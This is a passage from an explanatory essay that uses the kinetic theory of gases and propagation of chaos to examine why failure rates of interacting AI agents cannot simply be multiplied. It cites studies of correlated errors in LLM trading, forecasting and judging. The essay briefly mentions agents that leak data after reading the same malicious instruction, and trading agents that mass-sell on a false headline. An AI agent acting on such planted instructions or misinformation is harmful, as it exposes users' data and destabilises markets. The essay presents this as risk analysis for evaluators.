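at every time t up to a chosen end time, and for every s up to |log ε|. The product counts as zero wherever two spheres would overlap. The exponent θ is positive and depends only on the number of dimensions. Half of this integral is, to a close approximation, the largest error that the product formula can make in the probability of any event involving the s molecules.

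The theorem has several conditions:

- The gas follows the Boltzmann-Grad scaling in two or more dimensions, and its spheres start out as in Lanford's theorem.
- The Boltzmann equation has a solution f up to the end time, and f falls off at high velocities at least as fast as a bell curve.
- The initial distribution and its rate of change in space fall off in the same way at high velocities, and they also become small enough at large distances.
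- The diameter ε is small enough, and how small it must be depends on the end time and on the bounds in the other conditions.

The second condition is restrictive. According to *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians know that unique, well-behaved solutions exist for long times only in specific settings, such as close to equilibrium. If a solution exists forever, the end time can grow as ε shrinks, but only at the slow rate of log |log ε|.

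The range of s is also narrow. With ε = 10⁻⁶, |log ε| is about 13.8, so the theorem covers groups of up to 13 molecules out of a trillion. Deng and colleagues note that their method could reach groups as large as a small power of 1/ε, but that for groups of about 1/ε molecules the bound might fail even at time zero. The theorem therefore establishes independence for small groups within the gas and gives no equally strong result for all N molecules together.

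The bound is also not useful for calculating the error in a real gas. In three dimensions the proof sets θ to 1/354,294, so with ε = 10⁻⁶ the right-hand side is 0.99996, while the integral could hardly exceed 2 even without the bound. The true error is probably far smaller, since Deng and colleagues expect the best exponent for a single molecule to be just below 1. They proved that the error vanishes in the limit, which had been the missing step in deriving the equations of fluids from Newton's laws for a thin gas of hard spheres. That derivation is part of the sixth problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. Yu Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, which Spektrum's *Fields-Medaille 2026* links to this work.

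The result does not depend on the simplification that molecules are hard spheres. In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026) proved the same kind of bound for molecules that repel each other over a short distance. They had to handle collisions that last long enough for a third molecule to join in, and small groups of molecules that collide an unlimited number of times. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof in three dimensions for a class of forces that can also include attraction. It covers any fixed number of molecules but, as Deng, Jiang and Wu point out, gives no rate of convergence.

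### Measuring the departure from independence

The long-time proof works with cumulants, which measure what is left of a joint distribution after subtracting everything that smaller groups explain. For two molecules, the cumulant E is the difference between the joint distribution and the product:

f₂(z₁, z₂) = f(z₁) f(z₂) + E(z₁, z₂).

In the earlier example of two discs, every cumulant was zero before the collision. After it, one velocity component of each disc equalled 3 in a quarter of cases, and these were the same cases for both discs. If the discs were independent, both components would equal 3 in only 1/16 of cases, so the cumulant for that outcome is 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16.

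For three molecules, the formula has a term for each correlated pair and one for the whole group:

f₃ = f(z₁) f(z₂) f(z₃) + f(z₁) E(z₂, z₃) + f(z₂) E(z₁, z₃) + f(z₃) E(z₁, z₂) + E(z₁, z₂, z₃).

The last term can be nonzero even when the others are zero. For example, if we toss two fair coins and record whether they match, any two of the three results (first coin, second coin, match) are independent, but together they determine the third. Two heads and a match occur together with probability 1/4, while the product formula gives 1/8. The three-way cumulant is therefore 1/8, and no test of pairs would detect it.

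In a gas, the product term comes from collision histories that don't link the chosen molecules to each other, and the cumulants come from histories that do. Deng and colleagues proved that the integral of the absolute value of a cumulant for h molecules is at most ε^(αh), for some positive constant α. A cumulant can be large at the positions and velocities of molecules that have just collided, but these are rare enough that the integral is still tiny.

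### Why small correlations are not enough

The natural way to get past Lanford's time is to divide a long period into short steps of length τ and apply his kind of argument to each. But the molecules are no longer exactly independent after the first step, so this plan needs a rule that if the cumulants are small at the start of a step, they are still small at the end. Deng and colleagues show that no such rule can exist for any ordinary measure of size that stays the same when the velocities change sign.

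Such a rule would lead to a contradiction unless the gas was in equilibrium all along. After one step, the cumulants are small and H has fallen. Reversing every velocity leaves the cumulants exactly as small, so the rule would also apply to the reversed gas, and H should fall further under the Boltzmann equation. But the reversed gas retraces its path, as in Loschmidt's objection, so H must rise back to its value at time zero.

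Correlations of the same size can link molecules that have just collided or molecules that are about to collide, so a proof must keep track of how the correlations arose. The same problem limits an earlier theorem by Mario Pulvirenti and Sergio Simonella. It shows that if the cumulants, which measure the correlations, are small at every point at the start of a step, their integrals are small at the end. Having small integrals is a weaker property than being small at every point, so the argument cannot be repeated for the next step.

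Deng and colleagues keep the missing information by recording collision histories. At each step, they trace only the cumulants back into the previous step, because the Boltzmann equation already approximates the product part. They repeat this until time zero. Tracing everything back would reproduce Lanford's divergent series, but the cumulants are small enough to offset the growth in the number of terms. *On particles and waves* (2026) identifies the evolution of the cumulants as where irreversibility emerges.

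Whether the sum over histories stays small depends on recollisions. Each additional recollision multiplies the number of collision graphs by at most a power of |log ε|. It also multiplies the bound on each graph's probability by a small positive power of ε, because a recollision requires the molecules to move in precise directions. As ε shrinks, any positive power of ε outweighs any power of |log ε|, so graphs with many recollisions contribute almost nothing. The probability bound was the hardest part of the proof, and Deng and colleagues obtained it with an algorithm that cuts each graph into pieces of one or two collisions.

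### Propagation of chaos

Mark Kac formulated the general idea mathematically in 1956, using a much simpler model of a gas. His molecules have velocities but no positions, and random pairs collide at random times with random deflections. He asked whether molecules that start out independent remain so in the limit of a large number of molecules, and called this property propagation of chaos. The idea now applies to many kinds of interacting populations. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (Arnese and Lacker, 2026) defines it as follows. Chaos propagates if, for each fixed k, the joint distribution of k members approaches the product of k copies of one distribution as the population size n goes to infinity. Equivalently, the proportions of the population in each state converge to that distribution as n grows.

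Arnese and Lacker study populations in which each member responds to the distribution of the whole population and has its own random noise. If the response is smooth enough, they prove that the joint distribution of k members differs from the product by at most a constant times k/n. For ten members out of 10,000, the bound is a thousandth of the constant. The constant can grow exponentially with time, but it stays bounded if the interaction is weak and a strong enough force pulls members back together. When k is close to n, the bound guarantees almost nothing.

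Chaos propagates in these mean-field populations for a different reason than in a thin gas. A gas molecule has few partners, and each collision changes its velocity drastically, but its partners are almost always new. In a mean-field population, everyone affects everyone else all the time, but each member's influence shrinks as n grows. As Bodineau and colleagues explain, this difference shows up in the limiting equation, which is reversible, unlike Boltzmann's, when many particles interact through smooth, weak forces and have no noise of their own.

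Even where chaos propagates, a member can behave very differently in the population than it would alone. In one example, each member answers yes or no in every round, and the probability of yes is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the share that answered yes in the previous round. A member with nobody to follow has q = 0 and answers yes 10% of the time. In a very large population that starts at this rate, 18% answer yes in the next round and 24.4% in the one after. The share eventually settles at 50%, five times the rate for a member alone, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The members' answers within a round are still independent in the limit of infinite n, because q is not random in that limit.

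Arnese and Lacker's limiting equation has the same circular form:

dX = V(μ, X) dt + noise, where μ is the distribution of X.

The first term describes how a typical member X tends to move, and it depends on μ, the distribution that the equation is supposed to determine. The Boltzmann equation is circular in the same way, since the rate at which a molecule changes velocity depends on f. Propagation of chaos therefore justifies multiplying marginal distributions, but only those of members inside the population.

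Correlations too small to matter for small groups can still matter for error bars. With 1,000 members in the example, the correlation between two answers in the same round settles at about 0.0018. But these correlations add up over all the pairs, as they do for test runs, so the variance of the share answering yes is about 2.8 times what it would be for independent answers. The standard deviation is 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.6. Adding members doesn't remove the discrepancy, because the correlation shrinks like 1/n while the number of pairs grows like n².

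Bodineau and colleagues proved that, over short times, fluctuations in a gas around the average predicted by the Boltzmann equation have a typical size of 1/√N and follow a bell curve. They trace the noise driving these fluctuations to recollisions, which are too rare to affect the average but still affect the spread around it.

Randomness that reaches every member at once is a more serious problem. La Scala (2025), in *Optimal control of mean-field limit of multiagent systems*, models a large herd steered by a few herders. Each animal has its own noise, and the environment adds common noise that affects the whole herd. Animals that start out independent remain so in the limit of a large herd if there is no common noise, but common noise keeps their equations linked however large the herd becomes. The animals are still independent given the path of the common noise, because a known path acts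 like any other known influence. Mathematicians call this conditional propagation of chaos. The distribution that the animals share is random because it depends on that path. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that common randomness can keep even an infinite population correlated.

A small change to the yes-or-no example shows the effect. Before the first round, we toss one coin for the whole population and replace the 0.1 in the formula with 0.05 after heads or 0.15 after tails. The share answering yes now settles at 25% or 75%. For a given toss result, the answers are independent in the limit. Averaged over both results, each member still answers yes with probability 50%, but two members both answer yes 31% of the time, compared with 25% for independent members. The correlation between their answers is 0.25 and does not shrink as n grows.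 Counting a million members' answers after a single toss will therefore give a share very close to 25% or 75%, with a tiny error bar, rather than the true average of 50%.

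## How far does the comparison between molecules and AI agents hold?

Molecules in a thin gas remain statistically independent even though they collide, because they almost always collide with new partners. In a large mean-field population, interacting members remain independent because each has only a tiny influence on any other. Either reason might apply to AI agents if they resemble molecules in the relevant ways. The table lists the resemblances and the weakest point of each.

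| In a gas | Among AI agents | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule | Agent | Copies of one model share their weights |
| Velocity | Memory and context | A velocity is three numbers, but a context can hold a long book |
| Collision | Exchange of outputs | Reading a message may change only the reader |
| One-particle distribution f | Single-agent test result | f describes molecules inside the gas, but the test describes an agent on its own |
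| Product f(v) f(v₁) | Multiplied failure rates | The product covers pairs about to collide, but the rates cover all agents |
| Recollision | Contact between agents with a shared past | Agents often meet again on purpose |

The table supports an argument by analogy, but its matching columns don't make theorems about gases apply to agents. Agents that exchange outputs become dependent, as colliding molecules do, so multiplying their failure rates should work only if their pasts are mostly separate. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, current safety practice treats groups of agents as collections of independently safe parts, and multiplying failure rates is a numerical version of that view.

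### What carries over

Two agents have information in common after they interact, as two molecules do after they collide. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026) models a network of agents that answer a common question. On its turn, an agent's context contains the question, its private evidence, and the last answers that it and its neighbours gave. The agent then generates a new answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on everything in that context. A neighbour's answer can therefore affect every word of the new answer.

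Suppose agents A and B would each give a wrong answer 10% of the time if they worked alone. B reads A's answer, adopts it half the time and otherwise works independently. B's marginal error rate is still 10%, but the two agents are now wrong together 5.5% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. A collision changes both molecules, while this exchange changes only B's context. It still produces a correlation of 0.5 between A's and B's errors.

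Suppose a third agent, C, treats A's answer in the same way. B and C have never been in contact, but they are both wrong on the same question 3.25% of the time. An agent that consults B and C and takes their agreement as independent confirmation will underestimate the risk of error by a factor of more than three. This corresponds to a recollision, because earlier interactions already link the agents that come together.

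The analogy is weaker for agents that have finished interacting. The Boltzmann equation can ignore correlations between molecules that are moving apart after a collision, and an evaluator can do the same for agents if the aim is only to predict how a typical agent's behaviour will change over time. But two agents that have read the same malicious instruction may both leak data an hour later, even if they never interact again. To estimate the risk of simultaneous failures, an evaluator needs independence between agents in general, which is a stronger requirement than Boltzmann's assumption about molecules that are about to collide.

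The comparison works best for populations designed to resemble a gas. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that meet random partners and remember only their last five interactions. Its equation multiplies the fractions of agents in each memory state, as Boltzmann multiplied f by f₁. Simulations match the equation when the population is large enough, which in some cases means about 10,000 agents.

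### A test for a thin population

For agents that meet at random, a rough test is to compare k, the number of past contacts that still affect an agent, with M, the number of partners it could have met. If k is small enough compared with M, two agents about to interact probably have separate pasts.

Rubenthaler (2009), in *Central limit theorem through expansion of the propagation of chaos*, analyses a population of this kind by tracing its interactions backwards. The history of one particle starts with that particle alone and gains a member whenever someone already in it met someone new. Going back far enough for each particle to have had s contacts on average, a history has at most about eˢ members. Two histories of that size offer eˢ × eˢ pairs that might have met, and each pair meets at a rate of 1/M. Adding these rates up from s = 0 to s = k shows that the probability of a link between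 the two histories is at most

(e²ᵏ − 1) / (2M) = k/M + k²/M + 2k³/(3M) + …

The term k/M is the chance that the two have met before, and k²/M is the chance that they have a partner in common. The remaining terms cover longer chains of contacts. With 10,000 possible partners, the formula gives:

| Contacts per agent (k) | Met before | Met before or share a partner | Linked by any chain, at most |
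|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.30% | No useful limit |

How much the long chains matter depends on what passes along them. If the molecules in a litre of air met at random, chains of collisions would link nearly all of them after about 30 collisions each, which takes less than 30 billionths of a second. The Boltzmann equation still works long after that, because each collision mixes one velocity with another, and the effect of any single molecule soon becomes too scrambled to change the collision rate.

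Text can survive a long chain of contacts much better than the effects of a molecular collision can, because each agent can forward an instruction word for word. The test for whether a population is thin therefore depends on how agents pass messages on. If they summarise what they read and details fade at each step, it may be enough for k + k² to be far below M, where k is the number of contacts per agent and M is the number of possible partners. If they forward messages intact, e²ᵏ has to be far below 2M. By this stricter test, even a population with a million possible partners stops being thin at about seven contacts per agent.

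The number k also depends on memory. Starting an agent with an empty context resets its own k to zero, if it cannot reach old notes or files. Clearing one agent's context mid-project has less effect, because its partners may still have the information it sent them and can send it back.

Either version fails almost immediately in a small team. In a team of five, each member has only four possible partners, so k + k² reaches half of M after each has had one contact.

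### Where agents differ from molecules

Copies of a model are dependent even before they interact if they share a weakness that the evaluator doesn't know about, or if one input leads them all to the same mistake. Similarity alone doesn't make them dependent, since all the molecules in a simple gas also follow the same collision rule. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, emphasise that agents built on language models begin with extensive knowledge and expectations about social behaviour, unlike the blank-slate agents in many earlier studies of machine learning.

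Some gas models also have a source of correlation besides collisions. In *Propagation of chaos for the thermostatted Kac master equation* (2013), a force field accelerates all the particles between collisions while keeping their total energy constant. Both the field and the collisions create correlations, but chaos still propagates as the number of particles grows. Shared weights are more like the single coin toss for a whole population in the yes-or-no example above, because they affect each copy as strongly among a million copies as among ten.

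Agents also have no conservation law. An agent that sends a claim to a thousand others still has the claim. Two colliding molecules, by contrast, can only redistribute the energy and momentum they already have, which is why there is an equilibrium, Maxwell's distribution, in which collisions create no correlations. Granular materials such as sand are an intermediate case, because their particles lose energy when they collide. The simulations in *The Breakdown of Kinetic Theory in Granular Shear Flows* show that molecular chaos fails when the losses are large, because the particles' velocities are correlated before they collide.

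The difference in memory is one of scale. Krishnamurthy and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens and the largest context windows at around a million tokens, which allows about 10⁵ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ different contexts. Even Flint and colleagues' simple agents, which choose between two words and remember five interactions, can be in 1,365 different memory states. Physicists can measure a gas's velocity distribution, f, by sorting velocities into a manageable number of bins. There are too many contexts for an evaluator to do the same, so evaluators have to rely on a few broad categories such as "correct" and "incorrect". Agents in the same category may still react very differently to the next message.

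Unlike molecules, agents can choose their partners, and an agent may return to whichever one was helpful last time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also model networks in which such choices gradually give some agents far more influence than others. Partner choice weakens the test for a thin population. If an agent can reach 10,000 others but nearly always consults the same ten, M is effectively closer to ten.

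A low density of AI agents doesn't make their interactions independent if the agents can choose their partners. *Towards a quantitative kinetic theory of polar active matter* (2014) gives a physical parallel. In a gas whose particles only repel each other over short distances, lowering the density makes collisions of three or more particles rarer. But particles that attract each other can start orbiting each other, so they may stay in contact however much empty space surrounds them.

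But people can design the contacts between agents. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) lists choices that developers make, including who can address whom, which outputs are visible, who acts first and what agents remember. (The title alludes to Michel Foucault's "microphysics of power", not to gases.) A developer could therefore make a population more like a thin gas by assigning partners at random or clearing memories between tasks, though this would often make the agents somewhat worse at their work.

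Mean-field theory allows agents to meet the same partners repeatedly, but Carmona and Laurière list three conditions for it: the agents must be statistically interchangeable, each must have little influence on the others, and there must be very many of them. A software team of a planner, a programmer and a reviewer meets none of these conditions. Swapping their roles would change the outcome, the programmer may follow the planner's every instruction, and there are only three agents.

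Averaging over agents can also fail in large populations. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced the language models in simulated societies with simple statistical models fitted to their decisions, to test when one average agent could represent the whole population. If every agent reacts to the same population-wide figure, such as the inflation rate, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. In a simulated economy where each household perceived its own slightly wrong version of the figure, the error in predicting whether people would work stayed at about 0.018 for populations of 100 to 3,200 agents. Adding agents could not remove this error because the response to the figure was strongly curved, so the average response differed from the response to the average figure.

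For agents that react only to their neighbours, Itkin recommends equations that track pairs as well as single agents. This goes one step up the chain of equations that Boltzmann cut short. To use this approach, an evaluator would need data from tests of pairs of agents.

### Robots that turn away from each other

AI agents could also be compared with "active" particles, which move under their own power and respond to contact, as bacteria and some robots do. Many theories of these particles borrow the Boltzmann equation and its product formula. *Understanding Collective Dynamics of Soft Active Colloids by Binary Scattering* (2013) calls the formula "a rather strong assumption" and says it is unclear how well it holds, particularly when the particles begin to move together.

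Chen, Welch and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular chaos in dense active systems*, tested the assumption with toy robots. They placed each vibrating robot under an upturned round dish 7.3 centimetres wide and released 5 to 140 of them in an arena one metre across. When two dishes touched, the robots inside turned away from the point of contact. The team also simulated 1,000 particles that followed the same rule.

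Turning away can make a whole group move in the same direction, because two particles that have just avoided each other tend to leave on more similar courses. Chen and colleagues measured this effect with a number μ, which is the average change a collision makes to a pair's combined motion, counted along the direction in which the pair was already heading. Under molecular chaos μ should be constant at 2β/π, where β is the angle a particle turns in each time step of contact. In the simulations it fell as the particles formed clusters, and it closely followed

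μ = (1 − ρ) × 2β/π,

where ρ is the fraction of particles in clusters. With 40% of the particles in clusters, for instance, collisions align pairs only 60% as strongly as molecular chaos predicts. The robots behaved consistently with the formula. When they covered 70% of the arena, almost all of them were in clusters and μ was close to zero.

The formula for isolated pairs fails because neighbouring particles interfere. In open space, two particles collide only if their headings bring them together. Inside a cluster, other particles can push two together even when their headings point apart. When those two then turn away from the contact, their directions often become less similar. Such collisions are common enough in clusters to cancel the aligning effect of collisions caused by the particles' own headings.

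Chen and colleagues conclude that molecular chaos requires contacts to be much shorter than the time between them. Ordinary gases meet this condition even at fairly high densities, but active particles that cluster do not. Agents in a continuing conversation don't meet it either, since they spend most of their working time in contact with the same few partners. The robots have no language, long memory, choice of partner or complicated turning rule, so molecular chaos can fail without any of these.

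The experiment also suggests a remedy. Chen and colleagues sorted collisions into four kinds according to the particles' positions and headings, and assumed molecular chaos only within each kind. This let them derive the formula for μ without tracking larger groups. Evaluators might similarly measure failure rates separately for agents interacting for the first time and for agents working in an established team. It is unclear whether a few such categories would be enough for agents, because two conversations of the same kind can have very different content.

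### Sampling and dynamics

A statistician could object that the comparison confuses two kinds of independence. In an evaluation, "i.i.d." describes how the evaluator collects the data. The evaluator can draw tasks at random, give each run a fresh context and its own copy of the environment, and delete everything afterwards. If this isolation works, no run can affect another, so the design of the test makes the runs independent. Molecular chaos, by contrast, is a claim about dynamics. Nobody isolates molecules before each collision, so they have to remain independent despite all their earlier contact. On this view, a theory of collisions is no help in evaluating runs that never interact.

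The objection is correct for isolated test runs. Boltzmann's problem doesn't arise in those runs, and their error bars depend on ordinary statistical matters such as how the evaluator chose the tasks.

But physicists use a sampling assumption too. The theorems of Lanford and of Deng and colleagues assume that the molecules are very nearly i.i.d. at the start, and prove that they remain approximately independent as they collide. *Well-posedness and propagation of chaos for multi-agent models with strategies* (Baldi and Morandotti, 2025) does the same for mathematical agents that have positions and strategies.

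The evaluator's i.i.d. assumption therefore corresponds to the starting condition in physics, and isolating the runs can ensure that it holds. Molecular chaos corresponds to the assumption that agents stay nearly independent after release. Deployed agents may start with fresh contexts, and at that moment they may be as independent as the test runs were. They then read each other's messages, and whether they stay nearly independent depends on how they interact. Better sampling of isolated runs cannot settle this, because those runs contain no interaction.

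Krishnamurthy and colleagues show what a result about deployment would look like. They classify each agent's answer as correct, uncertain or hallucinated, and assume that each agent responds to the fractions of the whole population in each category instead of to its actual neighbours. They prove that these fractions follow a simple equation as the population grows. The fractions also settle at a single equilibrium if every change of category has a probability of at least ε and the population's influence on those probabilities stays below 3ε, on a suitable scale. The proof covers this simplified population, and they point out that its relevance to real language models depends on how accurate the simplification is. A shared past among agents can undermine the replacement of actual neighbours with population averages.

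The physics is therefore mainly relevant to predicting deployed behavior from test results. An evaluator who multiplies failure rates for interacting agents needs evidence that the agents remain nearly independent after they interact, either because they rarely meet partners with whom they share a past or because each has little effect on the rest. Even with that evidence, tests of isolated agents give the wrong rates to multiply if agents behave differently inside the population, as in the yes-or-no example.

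## Can AI agents fail together without ever interacting?

Agents that never exchange a message can still fail together if their failures have a common cause, such as the same weakness in their weights, a faulty software update or a news story they all read. Keeping the agents apart does not remove that cause.

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each one fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is about 8 in 100 million. If every failure comes from a trigger that makes all 100 agents fail on the same day, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is one a day in both cases, so dependence alone changes the spread, not the mean.

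Most real cases probably lie between these extremes, and the table adds two intermediate examples. In the "shared fault" case, a fault makes all 100 agents fail on 0.1% of days, and on other days each agent independently has a 0.9% chance of failing. In the "hard days" case, the work is unusually difficult on 9% of days, and on those days each agent independently has an 11% chance of failing. No agents fail on ordinary days.

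| Case | Average failures a day | Correlation between two agents | Ten or more fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0.000008% of days | Practically never |
| Shared fault | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1% of days | 0.1% of days |
| Hard days | 1 | 0.1 | 6% of days | Practically never |
| Always together | 1 | 1 | 1% of days | 1% of days |

Testing a single agent over many days would give a failure rate of 1% in all four cases. But a test of 1,000 runs in one afternoon would sample the common cause only once. In the "hard days" case, such a test on an ordinary day would find no failures. The agents in that case are independent once the kind of day is known, like the herd animals under common noise.

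### How many independent agents a group is worth

People often put one question to several agents and average the answers or take a vote, hoping that individual errors will cancel. How well this works depends on how correlated the errors are. Let each of n outputs have variance σ², and let r be the average correlation over all pairs. The variance of the sum is then nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ², where the second term adds up the covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

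Var(average) = (1 − r)σ²/n + rσ²

The first term shrinks as n grows but the second does not, so their sum cannot fall below rσ². The large mean-field populations had no such floor because their correlation shrank in proportion to 1/n. A common cause, however, can keep r constant no matter how many agents join.

An average of independent outputs has variance σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent outputs whose average would vary as much as the correlated one:

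n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is n divided by the design effect from survey statistics, with agents in place of test questions. As n grows, it approaches 1/r.

| Average correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective sample size measures how precise an average is, not the chance of a mass failure. In both the "shared fault" and "hard days" cases, r is 0.1 and the 100 agents are worth about nine independent ones. Yet all 100 fail on one day in a thousand in the first case and practically never in the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail at once. Similarly, in the earlier example of two coin tosses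 and whether they match, the three results are not independent together, even though any two of them are.

### Seven models that trade shares

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the variance floor for language models that trade shares. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied in recent price trends, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's true value and its price. The models had no contact with each other. For each model, the team averaged five answers per scenario and fitted a straight line to predict its order size from the gap. They called the predicted part of the order "corrective" because such orders push the price towards the true value. They then correlated the remaining parts for each pair of models.

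The leftover part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over many models could not reduce it below 0.010. These figures imply an average correlation of just under 0.5, so averaging even an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones. The variance of the average across randomly drawn groups of two to eight models also closely followed the formula, but this is a weak check because the groups came from the same seven models.

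Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the leftover part can include well-reasoned responses, so it is not necessarily error. A line fitted only to the gap leaves out any reaction to trends or analysts' views. If models all react sensibly to these, their leftover parts will be correlated too.

More strikingly, the correlation rises with capability. For each of the 21 pairs formed by seven models, the team compared the correlation with the two models' average capability, measured either by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by ratings based on users' preferences. Capability was a strong predictor on both measures, with t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) of 4.88 and 3.94 respectively.

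But the 21 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could affect more than a quarter of the data. Ross and colleagues report no correction for this, and their p-value of 0.001 for the preference ratings is what an ordinary regression on 21 independent observations would give. Chen had the same problem in a study of 455 groups of three models drawn from a pool of 15, and found that intervals that ignored the overlap were about three times too narrow. If the same factor applied here, the t-statistics would fall to about 1.6 and 1.3, too low to rule out chance.

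The paper also reports that models from the same provider were not significantly more correlated than models from different providers, and concludes that using more providers would not address the main source of the correlation. Its appendix lists eight models, two from each of four providers, so any seven of them include only three same-provider pairs, which is too few to show that the provider doesn't matter.

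### One false story for a whole market

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single share whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and later fell to 90. In each simulation, some traders ran on one language model and the rest traded at random. The language-model traders received a noisy estimate of the true value, and the price moved with the balance of buying and selling.

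When this estimate was the models' main information, replacing random traders with language models steadily brought the price closer to the true value. With only language models trading, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the smallest gap because it traded most aggressively whenever the price was wrong. Acting alike did no harm here because the traders had good information.

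In a second set of simulations, every trader read the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and value was now five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. All the models' orders had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were generic and mixed, but with the misleading comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

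The comments gave the traders a common cause of error, but also changed how each one behaved. An agent that believed them would misjudge the share's value even if no other trader were a language model. One could isolate the effect of sharing by giving each trader a different false story, some too optimistic and some too pessimistic, so that the errors could cancel. Ross and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their traders also interacted by reacting to a price that their own orders had moved. Because each market used only one language model, the simulations did not test whether the higher correlation between more capable models makes a market less stable.

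Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that a single false headline can make AI agents fail together. Three newer models each sold their entire holding after reading it. They did the same after reading a fake press release from 2000 that had wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's value within 16 minutes. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decisions as these models, the headline caused a crash in every run, because all the sell orders arrived in the same decision cycle.

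The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs. Automatic halts and loss limits that worked without input from the language model did prevent the crash. Such safeguards leave the agents' decisions just as correlated, but they limit the damage from a shared mistake.

### Copies and cousins

Agents can share mistakes on ordinary questions too, not only in markets where everyone trades on the same news. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on questions about common misconceptions. The copies bet on the answers in a simulated prediction market, where the price serves as a combined forecast. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using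 anywhere from 5 to 40 agents barely changed that number. A market of ten picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

Begin and colleagues also ran copies of four models separately, without a market price that could let them copy each other. The average correlation between copies of the same model was 0.68. For Llama, the correlation was 0.59 and 0.65 in two sets of separate runs, compared with 0.66 in markets where all ten traders were honest, so nearly all the dependence existed without any contact between the agents.

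Much of it comes from the questions, because copies can answer each question independently and still tend to fail on the same ones, as in repeated trials of the customer-service tasks. The figure of 1.4 therefore applies only to agents that all answer the same questions. Ten copies that each answer a different, randomly drawn question could still count as ten independent agents. For a model that serves thousands of users, the risk of mass failure depends on how often many users' requests contain the same trigger at the same time.

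Begin and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In Tulu 3, an open family of models whose developers published versions from before and after this stage, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. Making the models' choice of words more random reduced the correlation, but even at a fairly high setting ten agents were equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

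Using different models helps more, but not enough to make the agents independent. The correlation between the four models in the same study was 0.40, which would make ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Kohli (2026) found almost the same correlation among larger models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

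All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. *Scaling Sameness*, Gradient Institute's explainer on groups of similar agents, warns that a shared failure can look like successful corroboration. People also disagreed about some of the items, but Kohli found that this kind of difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved, or 14% with a finer measure.

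### When every model is wrong

A larger pool of models does not guarantee that at least one will be right. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of AI models predicted such joint failures on only 2.3% of the problems.

To explain the excess, Chen uses a common-shock model, which works like the "shared fault" case. A fraction π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each of m models fails independently with probability α. The chance that all of them fail is

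π + (1 − π)αᵐ

As m grows, the second term approaches zero, so the chance approaches π. The estimate is based on only 17 such problems, so its 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 could be errors in the test, since an incorrect answer key would make all 67 models appear wrong.

Multiple-choice tests can hide this kind of failure, because one of many models will often guess correctly. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. But when he removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, he found ten that every model got wrong. Agents at work rarely have a list of answers to choose from, so multiple-choice results may understate how often they all fail together.

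### Do better models fail together more often?

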